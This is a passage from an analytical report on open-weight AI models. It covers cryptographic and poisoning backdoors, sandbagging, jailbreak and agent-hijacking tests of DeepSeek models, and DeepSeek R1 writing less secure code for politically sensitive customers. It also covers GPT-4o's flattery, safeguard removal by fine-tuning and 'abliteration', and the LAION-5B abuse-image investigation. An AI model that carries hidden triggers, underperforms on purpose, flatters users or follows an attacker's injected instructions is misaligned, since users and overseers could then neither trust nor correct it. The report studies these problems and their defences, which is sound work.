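h(x) = sign( Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> cos(2π(g<sub>i</sub>·x + b<sub>i</sub>)) )

where x is the input as a list of numbers. The g<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are chosen at random and stay fixed, and training sets only the w<sub>i</sub>. The sign of the total decides between two answers, such as approve and reject. The attacker trains the model honestly on the data the bank supplied but rigs the random numbers. They look random, yet adding one secret list of numbers to any input moves every cosine by about half a turn. This flips the sign of each cosine, so the total changes sign and the answer reverses.

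An inspector who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers cannot tell this network from a clean one without solving a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. The second kind of backdoor replaces the cosines with a simpler function, the ReLU, and its proof assumes that a different problem is hard. In both kinds, the attacker adds the same secret to every input, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to find the secret and use the backdoor too. The signature version does not have this weakness.

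Unlike these networks, large language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of their weights rather than just the last set. Goldwasser and colleagues did not show that rigged random numbers would survive such training, and they left open whether one backdoor could be both invisible in the weights and impossible for others to copy. Their theorems rule out a method that would certify any model as clean, whatever its design, but they do not prove that backdoors in open-weight language models are undetectable.

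Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a partly reassuring reply. In many attacks, the attacker influences the model only through poisoned training examples, some with the trigger and some without. If training on 1,000 such examples produces a model that responds correctly to new triggers, the training procedure has learned the attacker's rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples, such as a good signature scheme, cannot enter the model this way.

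Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the text, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as they received more examples. When the rule depended on a harder secret of a kind used in cryptography, neither did better than chance.

The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which the weights don't automatically provide. Kaneko expects them to come from red-teaming or from investigations after an attack. The argument also doesn't cover attackers who rig the random numbers or write a backdoor directly into the weights. The defender therefore has some protection when a stranger has slipped poisoned examples into an honest developer's data, but much less when the model's publisher is the attacker.

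### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running a classifier on several slightly altered copies of an input and averaging the results. If the loan model's backdoor depends on the last digits of an amount, small random changes to those digits will usually break the signature while hardly affecting an honest application. But the defender has to guess how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that survives it, and too much noise makes the model's ordinary answers less accurate.

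Further training is another option. In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct answer from a test restored both sandbagging models to full performance on that kind of test. The same training sometimes improved clean models too, so it was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. But Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to build a network that standard training leaves completely unchanged, so its backdoor survives.

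Lin (2026) describes a defence called Locphylax, in which the defender first plants extra backdoors with known triggers. This draws the model's internal representations of its backdoors together, including any that were already there. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when the known triggers appear, which also weakens the unknown backdoors. In tests on several language models, attacks succeeded 4.41% of the time on average after this treatment, and the models' ordinary performance changed by at most half a percentage point. The tests used known types of attack, so they don't guarantee that Locphylax would work against a backdoor designed to evade it.

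Only someone who controls the weights can retrain a model like this. A power company worried about its downloaded model could retrain it without waiting for the developer, as it would have to with a closed model.

### What the training data adds

Publishing the weights lets outsiders run almost any experiment on a model, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reasonably counts independent audits among the benefits. But running experiments is an indirect way to inspect a model. The auditors in these studies mostly found behaviours that showed up when they asked the right questions, or fixed triggers that the model had memorised. They did much worse when someone had tried to hide the behaviour, and they had no reliable way to show that a model had no hidden behaviour.

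Training data can make the same search much simpler. In the whale example, an inspector with the training questions and answers could find the hidden behaviour without interpreting any weights. They could count unusual strings, notice that "DEPLOY-7" appeared in a fifth of the questions, and see that every answer to those questions mentioned whales.

Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that users often don't know whether anyone has checked a published model's data for poisoned examples, but software can look for patterns even in data that is too large to read. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a search for unexpected correlations in the published data from the later stages of Tulu 3's training. The search exposed a specific behaviour that the model had learned from prompts with special formatting. An inspector who has both weights and data can also use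 suspicions from the model's internals to decide what to search for in the data, as Anthropic's auditing agent did.

CISA's warning about releases that withhold training data therefore applies especially to backdoors. But even complete training data would not expose all of them. The rigged random numbers that Goldwasser and colleagues describe leave no trace in the data, and neither does a backdoor written into the weights after training.

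## DeepSeek R1: flaws and repairs by outsiders

Researchers themselves planted most of the hidden behaviours in those studies, but DeepSeek R1 already had unwanted behaviour when it was released. Outsiders found it, and another company tried to train some of it out of the weights.

DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion weights, in January 2025. It also published smaller "distilled" versions, made by further training existing models, such as Meta's Llama with 70 billion weights, on R1's answers. People who don't want to run a model themselves can use DeepSeek's app or its API, which lets other programs send requests to the company's servers. DeepSeek can add filters to the app and the API that are not in the weights, so test results may depend on whether the tester used the app, the API or the downloaded weights.

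### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

Security companies soon tested DeepSeek's services as well as the model. VentureBeat lists a database that Wiz found exposed in January 2025, vulnerabilities that NowSecure found in the iPhone app, and a Cisco test in which jailbreaks succeeded 100% of the time. Only Cisco's result was about the model; the database and the app were ordinary software under DeepSeek's control, and their faults had nothing to do with publishing weights.

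Cisco later tested eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3.1 but not R1. It only sent text and read the replies, so it could have tested closed models the same way. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded 26% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, and up to ten times as often as single prompts. Cisco sells the testing system it used. It also noted that DeepSeek's technical reports, unlike those of OpenAI and Google, did not acknowledge safety or security.

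The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the results in September 2025. The most secure DeepSeek model, an updated R1 called R1-0528, still answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents on American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

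The announcement is also political. It quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that American AI "dominates", and it gives the hijacking result as a ratio without the underlying rates. The jailbreak figures come from a single technique, which may have suited some models better than others, although Cisco's early test had pointed the same way.

Attacks like these consist of text, so testers can run them through an API, but those who download the weights know exactly which model they are testing. CAISI downloaded the weights of a later Chinese model for NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and warned that tests through the developers' APIs might give different results, especially on security. GLM-5.2's results also suggest that open-weight models need not be so easy to hijack. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, although it withstood CAISI's automated attacks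 for less time than closed American models did.

### Insecure code for sensitive customers

CrowdStrike, a security company, looked for a much less obvious failure than the one jailbreak tests look for. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes what happened when the company's researchers told R1 whom it was writing code for.

They wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer that had no bearing on the task, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. One description was blank, as a baseline. The researchers sent each of the 6,050 combinations five times, or 30,250 requests per model, and had another model score the security of the code from 1 to 5. A person scored 85 of the responses as a check, and the scoring model was right about which code was vulnerable 91% of the time.

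R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added description, and 27.2% of the time when it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is roughly right in relative terms, but the rate rose by only eight percentage points. R1 gave 250 responses to each description, so the comparison is between about 48 vulnerable programs and 68. Comparing 120 descriptions with a baseline would produce about six significant results at the usual 5% level by chance alone, and CrowdStrike does not describe any correction for this. But chance is unlikely to explain why the effect appeared for Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, the names that the Chinese government is most sensitive about. CrowdStrike found the same pattern, often stronger, in a distilled version of R1.

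In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete web app on a Uyghur theme. The app let people sign up and had a panel for administrators, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and see the users' data. Each time the researchers repeated the request, the app had severe flaws. When they asked for a football fan club's website instead, R1 made much milder mistakes.

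Anyone could have sent these requests to DeepSeek's API, but CrowdStrike ran the full model itself to rule out any filters there. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the program in detail in its reasoning. Ruling out filters mattered most for these refusals, because it showed that they came from the weights.

How the flaws got there is less clear. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suspects that DeepSeek trained R1 to comply. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't teach the model to write bad code on purpose. R1 may instead have learned to associate certain names with bad things, and this may have affected the code it wrote for those customers. Without the training data, outsiders can't test that explanation properly.

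Journalists had noticed R1's evasions about Tiananmen Square by the end of January 2025, while CrowdStrike published its finding about R1's code in late November. The effect on code is much harder to notice because R1 sometimes writes insecure code for any user, so the effect appears only when somebody compares hundreds of answers.

### A list of refused topics

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tried to find every subject that a model refuses to discuss. They wrote the start of the model's answer, with words to the effect that it remembered the full list of forbidden topics, and let it continue. They then used each topic it produced to start another round. To check a topic, they had the model write six requests about it and then respond to them. They counted the topic as refused if the model failed to write or carry out at least half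 of the requests.

To find out how much this method missed, the researchers tested it on Tulu 3, a model with known refusals. Its safety training data is public and covers 36 topics. The method found 83% of them, while simply asking the model found 77%. The difference was much larger on the distilled R1 with 70 billion weights, where the method revealed many subjects that are sensitive in China and simply asking revealed none.

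People can always write the start of an answer on their own copy of a model. Anthropic's API also allowed this at the time, but the APIs for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did not. Open weights therefore made this audit possible without any company's cooperation, but they did not show where the refusals came from. Rager and colleagues note that a developer may have taught a refusal deliberately, or the model may have generalised from something else, and that auditors need the training data to tell which.

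For *R1dacted* (2025), researchers collected 10,030 prompts that R1 tends to censor and tried them on DeepSeek-V3, a general model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored about 13% of them. The comparison exaggerates the gap between the models because the researchers selected the prompts based on R1's responses, but it still suggests that much of the censorship entered during the training that turned V3 into R1.

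### Perplexity's repair

Perplexity, an American company best known for its AI search engine, trained R1 further to remove the censorship and named the new version *R1 1776*. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a newsletter report, describes the method. Human experts identified about 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity then built a classifier that recognised text about them in several languages, used it to pick out 40,000 prompts, and fine-tuned R1 on questions and answers. According to The Decoder, finding accurate and well-reasoned answers was one of the hardest parts, and the company did not disclose exactly where it got them.

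To test the result, Perplexity put together more than 1,000 examples on sensitive subjects and had people and other models judge whether the answers were evasive. It reported that the modified model was uncensored and still did as well as R1 at maths and reasoning. It published the new weights under a licence that lets anyone use them, including commercially.

R1 1776 is the kind of example the July letter lacks. An outside company repaired a flaw in a published model without asking the developer, which nobody outside OpenAI could have done with GPT-4o. But the repair required more judgment than most software fixes do, because people disagree about what a model should say about Taiwan, while nobody thinks OpenSSL should send strangers the contents of a server's memory. Users of R1 1776 also have to trust answers whose sources Perplexity has not fully disclosed.

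### The refusals return

Rager and colleagues then examined a version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. They compared the original, which stored each weight in 16 bits, with a compressed copy that used 8 bits per weight and so took half the memory. Companies often use this kind of compression, called *quantization*, because it makes models cheaper to run and usually has little effect on their performance.

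Compressing the model made it refuse 10 groups of topics, none of which the uncompressed version refused. When the researchers told each version to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the uncompressed one described the protests and the crackdown, while the compressed one replied that it could not answer. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the uncompressed version but was serving the compressed one to customers through its API. Perplexity had corrected this by 8 April 2025.

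Compression could undo a repair that depends on many small adjustments to the weights. Suppose it rounds every weight to the nearest hundredth. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.502 to 0.504, both values become 0.50, and the change disappears. If fine-tuning moved another weight from 0.504 to 0.506, the values become 0.50 and 0.51, and the change is five times as large. Rager and colleagues did not establish that this happened to R1 1776, but their finding led them to recommend that auditors test the exact version people will use.

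CAISI took this precaution with GLM-5.2, testing a compressed version because that seemed to be the one Z.ai served to its own users. It also checked that the compressed model matched Z.ai's published scores in science and maths. But such a check might not have caught Perplexity's problem, because a model can stay as good at maths while its refusals change.

### Why a change to weights is hard to check

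A programmer could read the few lines of code that fixed Heartbleed and see that they would stop every message exploiting the bug, including ones nobody had tested.

A reviewer of R1 1776 can easily subtract R1's weights from the new ones, with up to 671 billion numbers in each set, but cannot tell from the result that the model will now discuss Tibet, or that it will stop doing so when somebody rounds the weights. To find this out, the reviewer has to question the model and generalise from its answers.

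If Perplexity's model had given no evasive answers to 1,000 test questions, the company could, by a standard statistical rule, be about 95% confident that the true rate on questions of that kind was below 0.3%. This would be good evidence about similar questions put to the same copy, but little evidence about a compressed copy and none about behaviour that the questions did not cover. Perplexity measured evasiveness, maths and reasoning, so its tests could not have shown whether R1 1776 still wrote worse code for customers in Tibet, a flaw that CrowdStrike had not yet reported.

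### Contributions and forks

Perplexity published its repair as a separate model. In open-source software, it could also have sent the change back to the original project. Intel and AMD do this when they add support for their chips to Linux, which benefits all Linux users. A programmer who disagrees with a project's direction can instead make a *fork*, a copy that develops independently. Apple built Darwin, the system underneath macOS, from existing open-source code.

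Nobel and colleagues argue that open weights allow neither contributions nor forks. To contribute an improvement with any confidence, a person has to predict how it will affect the rest of the model, which requires understanding the training data and experimenting with it. They also don't regard a fine-tuned model as a real fork, because the person who made it can't rebuild the model from its data or change its architecture, and has to update the changes whenever the original developer releases a better model.

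R1 supports the argument about contributions, although technical difficulty was only part of the problem. A Chinese company subject to the rules that CrowdStrike describes could hardly have accepted Perplexity's change, even if merging weights were as easy as merging code. In the September 2025 evaluation, which included two later DeepSeek models, NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

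The argument about forks is too strong. R1 1776 has its own name, publisher and purpose, and people have built on it. Its Hugging Face page showed 57,030 downloads in a month and listed 11 fine-tuned models, 12 compressed versions and one merge (a model that combines the weights of two or more models) made from it. The architecture is also less of a barrier than Nobel and colleagues suggest. To make its distilled versions of R1, DeepSeek trained models with other architectures on R1's answers, which transferred much of R1's behaviour to them.

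Nobel and colleagues are right about the burden of keeping a fork up to date. A programmer who maintains a software fork can often apply the same few changed lines to the next official version. But to uncensor R1-0528, Perplexity would have to fine-tune that model too and repeat all its tests, though it could save some work by reusing the prompts and answers it already has.

Fully open models are closer to ordinary open-source software. If such a model refuses harmless questions about a subject, an outsider can search the safety data for the examples that taught it to refuse, delete them, and propose the shorter dataset to the developer. Reviewers can read that change, but somebody still has to pay to retrain the model and test the result, which will differ from the old model in other ways.

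Even Tulu 3 allows this only in part. Its version with 8 billion weights is a fine-tuned Llama 3.1, whose training data Meta has not published. An outsider can therefore redo Tulu's safety training but not the underlying model's training. OLMo's developer publishes the data for that earlier training too, so anyone who can afford a full fork can make one.

### How flaws and updates spread

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model available through ChatGPT. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and OpenAI could not withdraw. The outsiders who tested GPT-4o did not have its weights either,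 but their findings led OpenAI to correct the model for everyone who used it through OpenAI.

DeepSeek can do the same for people who use its app or API. But people who downloaded R1 in January 2025 must choose to switch to later releases such as R1-0528, V3.1 and V4 Pro, and they may struggle to find out what a new model fixes. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) measures ability and cost, so a company can't use it to find out whether V4 Pro is harder to hijack.

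Flaws can spread without anyone intending it. Rager and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 answered questions on subjects sensitive in China, while the distilled R1 that DeepSeek built from it refused them. DeepSeek's further training had evidently introduced the refusals. Changing the original R1 would not remove them from the distilled model or from any product already built on it.

Tse and colleagues describe this as the propagation of flaws. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models. They warn that when many products depend on a few base models, one unresolved flaw can make them all fail together. They concede that an update to open weights works only if downstream developers adopt it. Z.AI publishes open-weight models itself, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

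Their framework recommends releasing some models in stages, and Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, and Z.AI then made it available more widely and through its API. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staged release lets a developer correct flaws found early, while it still controls every copy.

Central control also means that users get whatever version the provider chooses, even if it is worse. OpenAI's users got the bad version of GPT-4o, and Perplexity's customers got the compressed R1 1776, while people who ran the uncompressed weights themselves kept the repair. A company with its own copy of a model can test an update and refuse it if it makes things worse. For example, DeepSeek's V3.1 was newer and more capable than R1-0528, but CAISI found it less secure, so a company that switched to it would have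 become easier to attack.

That advantage goes to companies that test each version before they decide. A company that does no testing keeps the version it has. If it still uses the original R1 to write code, it may never have heard of CrowdStrike's findings, and DeepSeek has no list of such companies to warn.

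## LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion: found by outsiders, never fully recalled

A publisher can stop offering a release even if it cannot reach everyone who already has it. Two organisations did this with an early version of Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight models that generate images from written descriptions, and with the dataset used to train it. LAION, a German non-profit, withdrew the dataset in December 2023 after outsiders found that it linked to images of child sexual abuse. Runway, an American company, took down the model's main page eight months later.

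### A public list of links

The dataset, LAION-5B, is a list of about 5.8 billion images on the public web. Each entry has the image's address, a caption and a few details such as its dimensions. LAION took the addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In its first statement on the affair, LAION (2023) stressed that it had offered only links and never the images. To train a model on the dataset, developers have to download the images from those addresses. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of the dataset. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, funded the dataset's development.

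### The Stanford investigation

In September 2023 an outsider warned the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the harmful use of technology, that LAION-5B seemed to contain abuse material. The person had been unable to get anyone to act. David Thiel, the group's chief technologist, gave this account in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility in public chats in 2021, according to 404 Media, and Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been flagging some of the images in forums since April 2023.

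Hardly anyone was reading the code that contained Heartbleed, whereas people had noticed something wrong with LAION-5B but had no lawful way to investigate. Thiel points out that the law forbids searching for such images and requires anyone who comes across one to report it. The images were also rare. Stanford eventually confirmed about one link in 5.8 million, so an auditor opening 1,000 random links a day would need about 16 years, on average, to reach one.

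Thiel's team therefore searched the list for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) without looking at any pictures, using several methods described in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). The main method used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. The researchers sent it a link, and the service fetched the image, computed a fingerprint and compared it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The first sample produced no matches, but later ones did. The team then used a classifier to look for abuse images that nobody had catalogued. The researchers sent suspected links to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such images.

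The team found 3,226 suspected images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. The other 2,218 were not necessarily false alarms, since the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says the Canadian centre confirmed matches "where possible". The researchers also reported the links to child-protection bodies so the images could be removed from the web.

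The models had probably learned from more of these images than Stanford could find. About 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked, and Thiel expected abuse images to disappear from the web faster than most other images. He told Hendrix that the true number was perhaps 30% to 50% higher than the number his team could analyse, and his gut feeling was that it might be two to five times higher.

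### What outsiders can learn about closed training data

Thiel could do the work only because LAION had published its list, though he expected some people to treat his findings as an argument against open-source AI. He suspects that other image models have the same problem to varying degrees, but he cannot check because their developers keep the training data private.

Testing a closed model's outputs would not show whether its training data included child abuse images. Fortune (2023) reports that, until the Stanford study, anti-abuse researchers thought image models produced such images by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from innocent photographs of children. A model that can do this could produce abuse images without having been trained on any. Even with the training data available, the Stanford team could not say how much the illegal images had contributed. Their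 report, quoted by 404 Media, says the images do not necessarily have a drastic influence on what the model produces, but probably have some.

Outsiders can learn something about a closed model by studying a public dataset it was trained on. Knowing Machines, a research project that also studied LAION-5B, says the closed image service Midjourney was trained partly on the dataset. Stanford's findings are therefore relevant to Midjourney too, although outsiders do not know which links it used or what it filtered out.

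A developer could have its data checked without publishing it, by computing fingerprints of its images and letting a child-protection body compare them with its own list. The public would then depend on the developer to arrange the check and report the result honestly. LAION's case shows that this is a weak guarantee even when the developer means well. LAION had filtered its dataset with keywords and its own classifier, but more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images remained. Thiel thinks LAION could have removed every image already known to child-protection organisations if it had consulted one while building the dataset.

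LAION faced a scandal and an inquiry from a Hamburg data-protection official because its dataset was public. A company with the same links in a private dataset would have faced neither, which gives developers a reason to keep their data secret. Thiel thought newer versions of Stable Diffusion had improved to some degree, but complained that their developers had also disclosed less about the training. He would like closed developers to open their training data to public audit.

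### Cleaning the dataset

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report. LAION (2024) complains that it heard about the findings from a journalist, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Ollama, by contrast, heard about Bleeding Llama three months before the public did. LAION's complaint seems fair, since people could keep downloading the list while LAION was unaware of the problem. But an earlier warning would not have brought back the copies already downloaded.

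Thiel at first thought that fixing the dataset would only require finding the bad links and deleting them. But the dataset was stored in a system that records every change. If LAION had deleted only the illegal links, the record would have provided a list of them, much as a software patch can point attackers to the flaw it fixes. LAION avoided this by deleting tens of millions of other entries at the same time, so almost all the links that differ between the two versions are unrelated.

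To find the illegal links, LAION used more than 16 million fingerprints of known images and links from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and has them removed. LAION already had fingerprints for the images in its dataset, computed in early 2023 after Nicholas Carlini and other outside researchers studied how an attacker might poison the dataset. It could therefore match the two lists without opening any links.

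The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024 with about 5.5 billion entries. LAION had removed 2,236 links to suspected abuse material, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. During this work, Human Rights Watch reported another 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm only some of these reports but removed the matching links anyway.

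LAION calls the 2,236 links an upper bound, because many were probably dead, and says the figure refutes claims of many thousands. That limit applies only to images the organisations had catalogued by July 2024. Fingerprint lists cannot count images that nobody has reported, and Thiel's much higher guess included such images.

LAION urged everyone with the old dataset to switch to the new one. Those who wanted to keep their copies could instead delete whatever wasn't on the new list. LAION cannot tell who did so. The Stanford Internet Observatory notes that no central authority hosts the images in a dataset like this, which makes it hard to clean the dataset or stop its distribution. Still, most holders had a strong reason to cooperate. The Observatory warned in its report that anyone who had downloaded the images, even in late 2023, probably had thousands of illegal ones. A university laboratory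 would want to get rid of them, much as a power company would want to replace a model with a backdoor.

### Withdrawing the model

Cleaning the list did not change the models already trained on the old version. Thiel's report recommended that developers retire models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked added safety measures, and that sites stop distributing them where feasible. Nine days after publication, he told Hendrix that he did not know of any models that had been removed. He thought most of the harm came from the models rather than the dataset.

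Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face until 29 August 2024, more than eight months after Stanford's report. Runway then removed it and called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. A few days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still public. Runway did not say whether his question or Stanford's report had influenced the removal.

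By then the model had spread well beyond that page. Thiel had estimated in December 2023 that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, since people could easily train it further on their own pictures and share the result. Runway's decision made the original harder to get, but it didn't remove the derived models, which other people had published, or the copies already downloaded to private computers, which nobody can count.

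Because the data is public, a developer could train a replacement on the cleaned dataset. Companies that use the original model for advertising or design might switch, but people who want to make abuse images would have no reason to. Starting from the replacement might not stop them anyway. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that offenders often train models on images of real victims, and cleaning LAION-5B does not remove images that offenders add themselves.

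A recall can also hamper the people it is supposed to help, because researchers who follow the rules lose access while offenders keep their copies. Thiel wanted distribution to stop, but he also told Hendrix that some researchers still needed to study Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the effect of its training data. He considers hosted image models easier to patch, even if their training data is no cleaner, because the company can block prompts and check pictures before users see them.

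### Misuse of open image models

The Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-safety organisation Thorn had already documented in *Generative ML and CSAM*, in June 2023, that offenders were using open-source image models. Casper and colleagues go further, writing that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse material. They base this on three other works, including a 2024 report by the Internet Watch Foundation, and not on their own measurements. The claim is plausible, because users of an open model can switch off any filter that comes with it and no provider sees what they generate.

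The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) describes this as a 14% increase on 2024, which implies about 7,000 that year. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports the foundation's count of still images for the first six months of 2026.

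| Period | AI-generated still images | AI-generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 (calculated from the 14% increase) | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | Not included in the count |

Videos became far more common in 2025, but the number of still images apparently fell by about a third before rising again in 2026. Offenders probably did not make fewer pictures in 2025, because the tools were getting better and easier to use. The Internet Watch Foundation warns in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that its totals depend on where analysts search and what the public reports, so year-to-year changes are a rough guide at best. AI-generated pictures made up about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the foundation recorded in 2025.

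None of these counts is broken down by the model used. The foundation connects the rise in videos with the many open-source video models that became available in 2025, and the timing fits, but the totals don't show how many videos came from those models. In at least five recent cases, people had made sexual images of schoolchildren, and Thiel said only that the tools appeared to derive from Stable Diffusion.

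Some of the misuse involves hosted services, whose users never receive any weights. The foundation's analysts found abuse images on chatbot services and found subscription sites that let customers generate their own. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) adds AI companion sites. The foundation does not say whether these services run on open or closed models. A subscription site may well run an open model that its operator has altered, in which case the open release made the service possible. Either way, keeping a model on a server does not protect anyone if the operator profits from the abuse. But authorities can cut off all of a service's customers by shutting it down, which they cannot do with a model that people have downloaded.

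British policy has started to deal with the copies. In February 2025 the government introduced a criminal offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse images. The offence covers people who already have such a model, whether or not its publisher has withdrawn it, but the police still have to find those people. The government also plans to let designated bodies test whether AI models can produce sexual images of children. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the technical means to run that test, but most people cannot lawfully do so.

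## Removing safeguards from open-weight language models

Anyone who runs an open image model can switch off the filter that comes with it. Developers of language models add a further safeguard by training them to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the model's weights, and people who have the weights can undo it. In 2023 this took some skill and up to $200 of rented computing. By May 2026 journalists could do it in under ten minutes with free software.

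### Why refusals can be undone

A language model learns most of what it knows in the first and longest stage of training, from trillions of words of text that may include material on chemistry or computer security. The developer then trains it on a much smaller set of examples to hold a conversation and refuse certain requests. This later training changes what the model does with its knowledge but mostly leaves the knowledge in place. Someone who wants to remove the refusals therefore only has to change the model's behavior, which takes far less training than teaching it chemistry.

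Companies that run closed models don't rely on this habit alone. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* describes how developers add layers of defence, such as software that screens requests and answers, so that one layer may catch what another misses. These extra layers are separate programs on the company's servers, so someone who downloads a model can run it without them. Meta offers protective tools to people who build on Llama, but while a company with a public chatbot has good reason to install them, a criminal does not. Casper and colleagues exclude such filters from their survey of safeguards for open-weight models because anyone who has the model can trivially disable them.

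Some closed models have a similar weakness, since their providers let customers fine-tune them. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to break down GPT-3.5's refusals with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can screen the examples customers submit and close their accounts, which a developer can't do once people have downloaded its model.

### A direction for refusal

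In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found out how models represent refusal internally. A model computes long lists of numbers as it reads a request. The researchers compared these numbers for harmful and harmless instructions and found a consistent difference, which they called the refusal direction. Their paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reports that chat models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests but complied far more often when the researchers suppressed this direction. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless instructions too.

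Supporters of open weights hope for discoveries like this one, in which outsiders with white-box access explained an important behaviour that nobody had programmed directly. Other researchers used the finding to design a defence called ReFAT, which simulates the suppression during training so that the model learns to refuse without relying on one direction. But the finding also led to "abliteration", a way of removing refusals permanently that is cheaper than most earlier methods. Arditi told the newsletter Transformer that he felt "a bit torn" about models altered this way (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

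A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), examined 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds were more similar to one another than to refusals of unclear requests or of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The paper concluded that the different kinds share a common core but that each also has its own features. Suppressing one direction therefore leaves other components of refusal in place, which may be one reason altered models still refuse some requests.

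### What removal costs

The $200 budget comes from 2023 work by Simon Lermen and colleagues, who fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 chat models. After fine-tuning, the largest model, with 70 billion weights, refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests. Besides spending the money, the researchers drew on their knowledge of how to train language models and had to assemble the training examples.

In May 2026, the Financial Times reported that it had removed the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes with a free tool and no specialist hardware (published in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. The newspaper tested altered models with Alice, a company that sells safety testing to AI developers and so benefits from concern about the problem. But Google did not dispute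 the findings, and called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

Removing the safeguards from one or two models doesn't show that every model is equally vulnerable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which other researchers had specially trained to resist it. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack and kept the most harmful result. They scored answers from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Every model scored at least 0.74 under the worst attack.

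The models lost some ability. Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth, so a model that started at 45% had to keep at least 40.5%. They set this limit because careless tampering can ruin a model. When they dropped the limit and looked only for harmful answers, the general test score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged may be of little use to a criminal, even if it agrees to help with anything.

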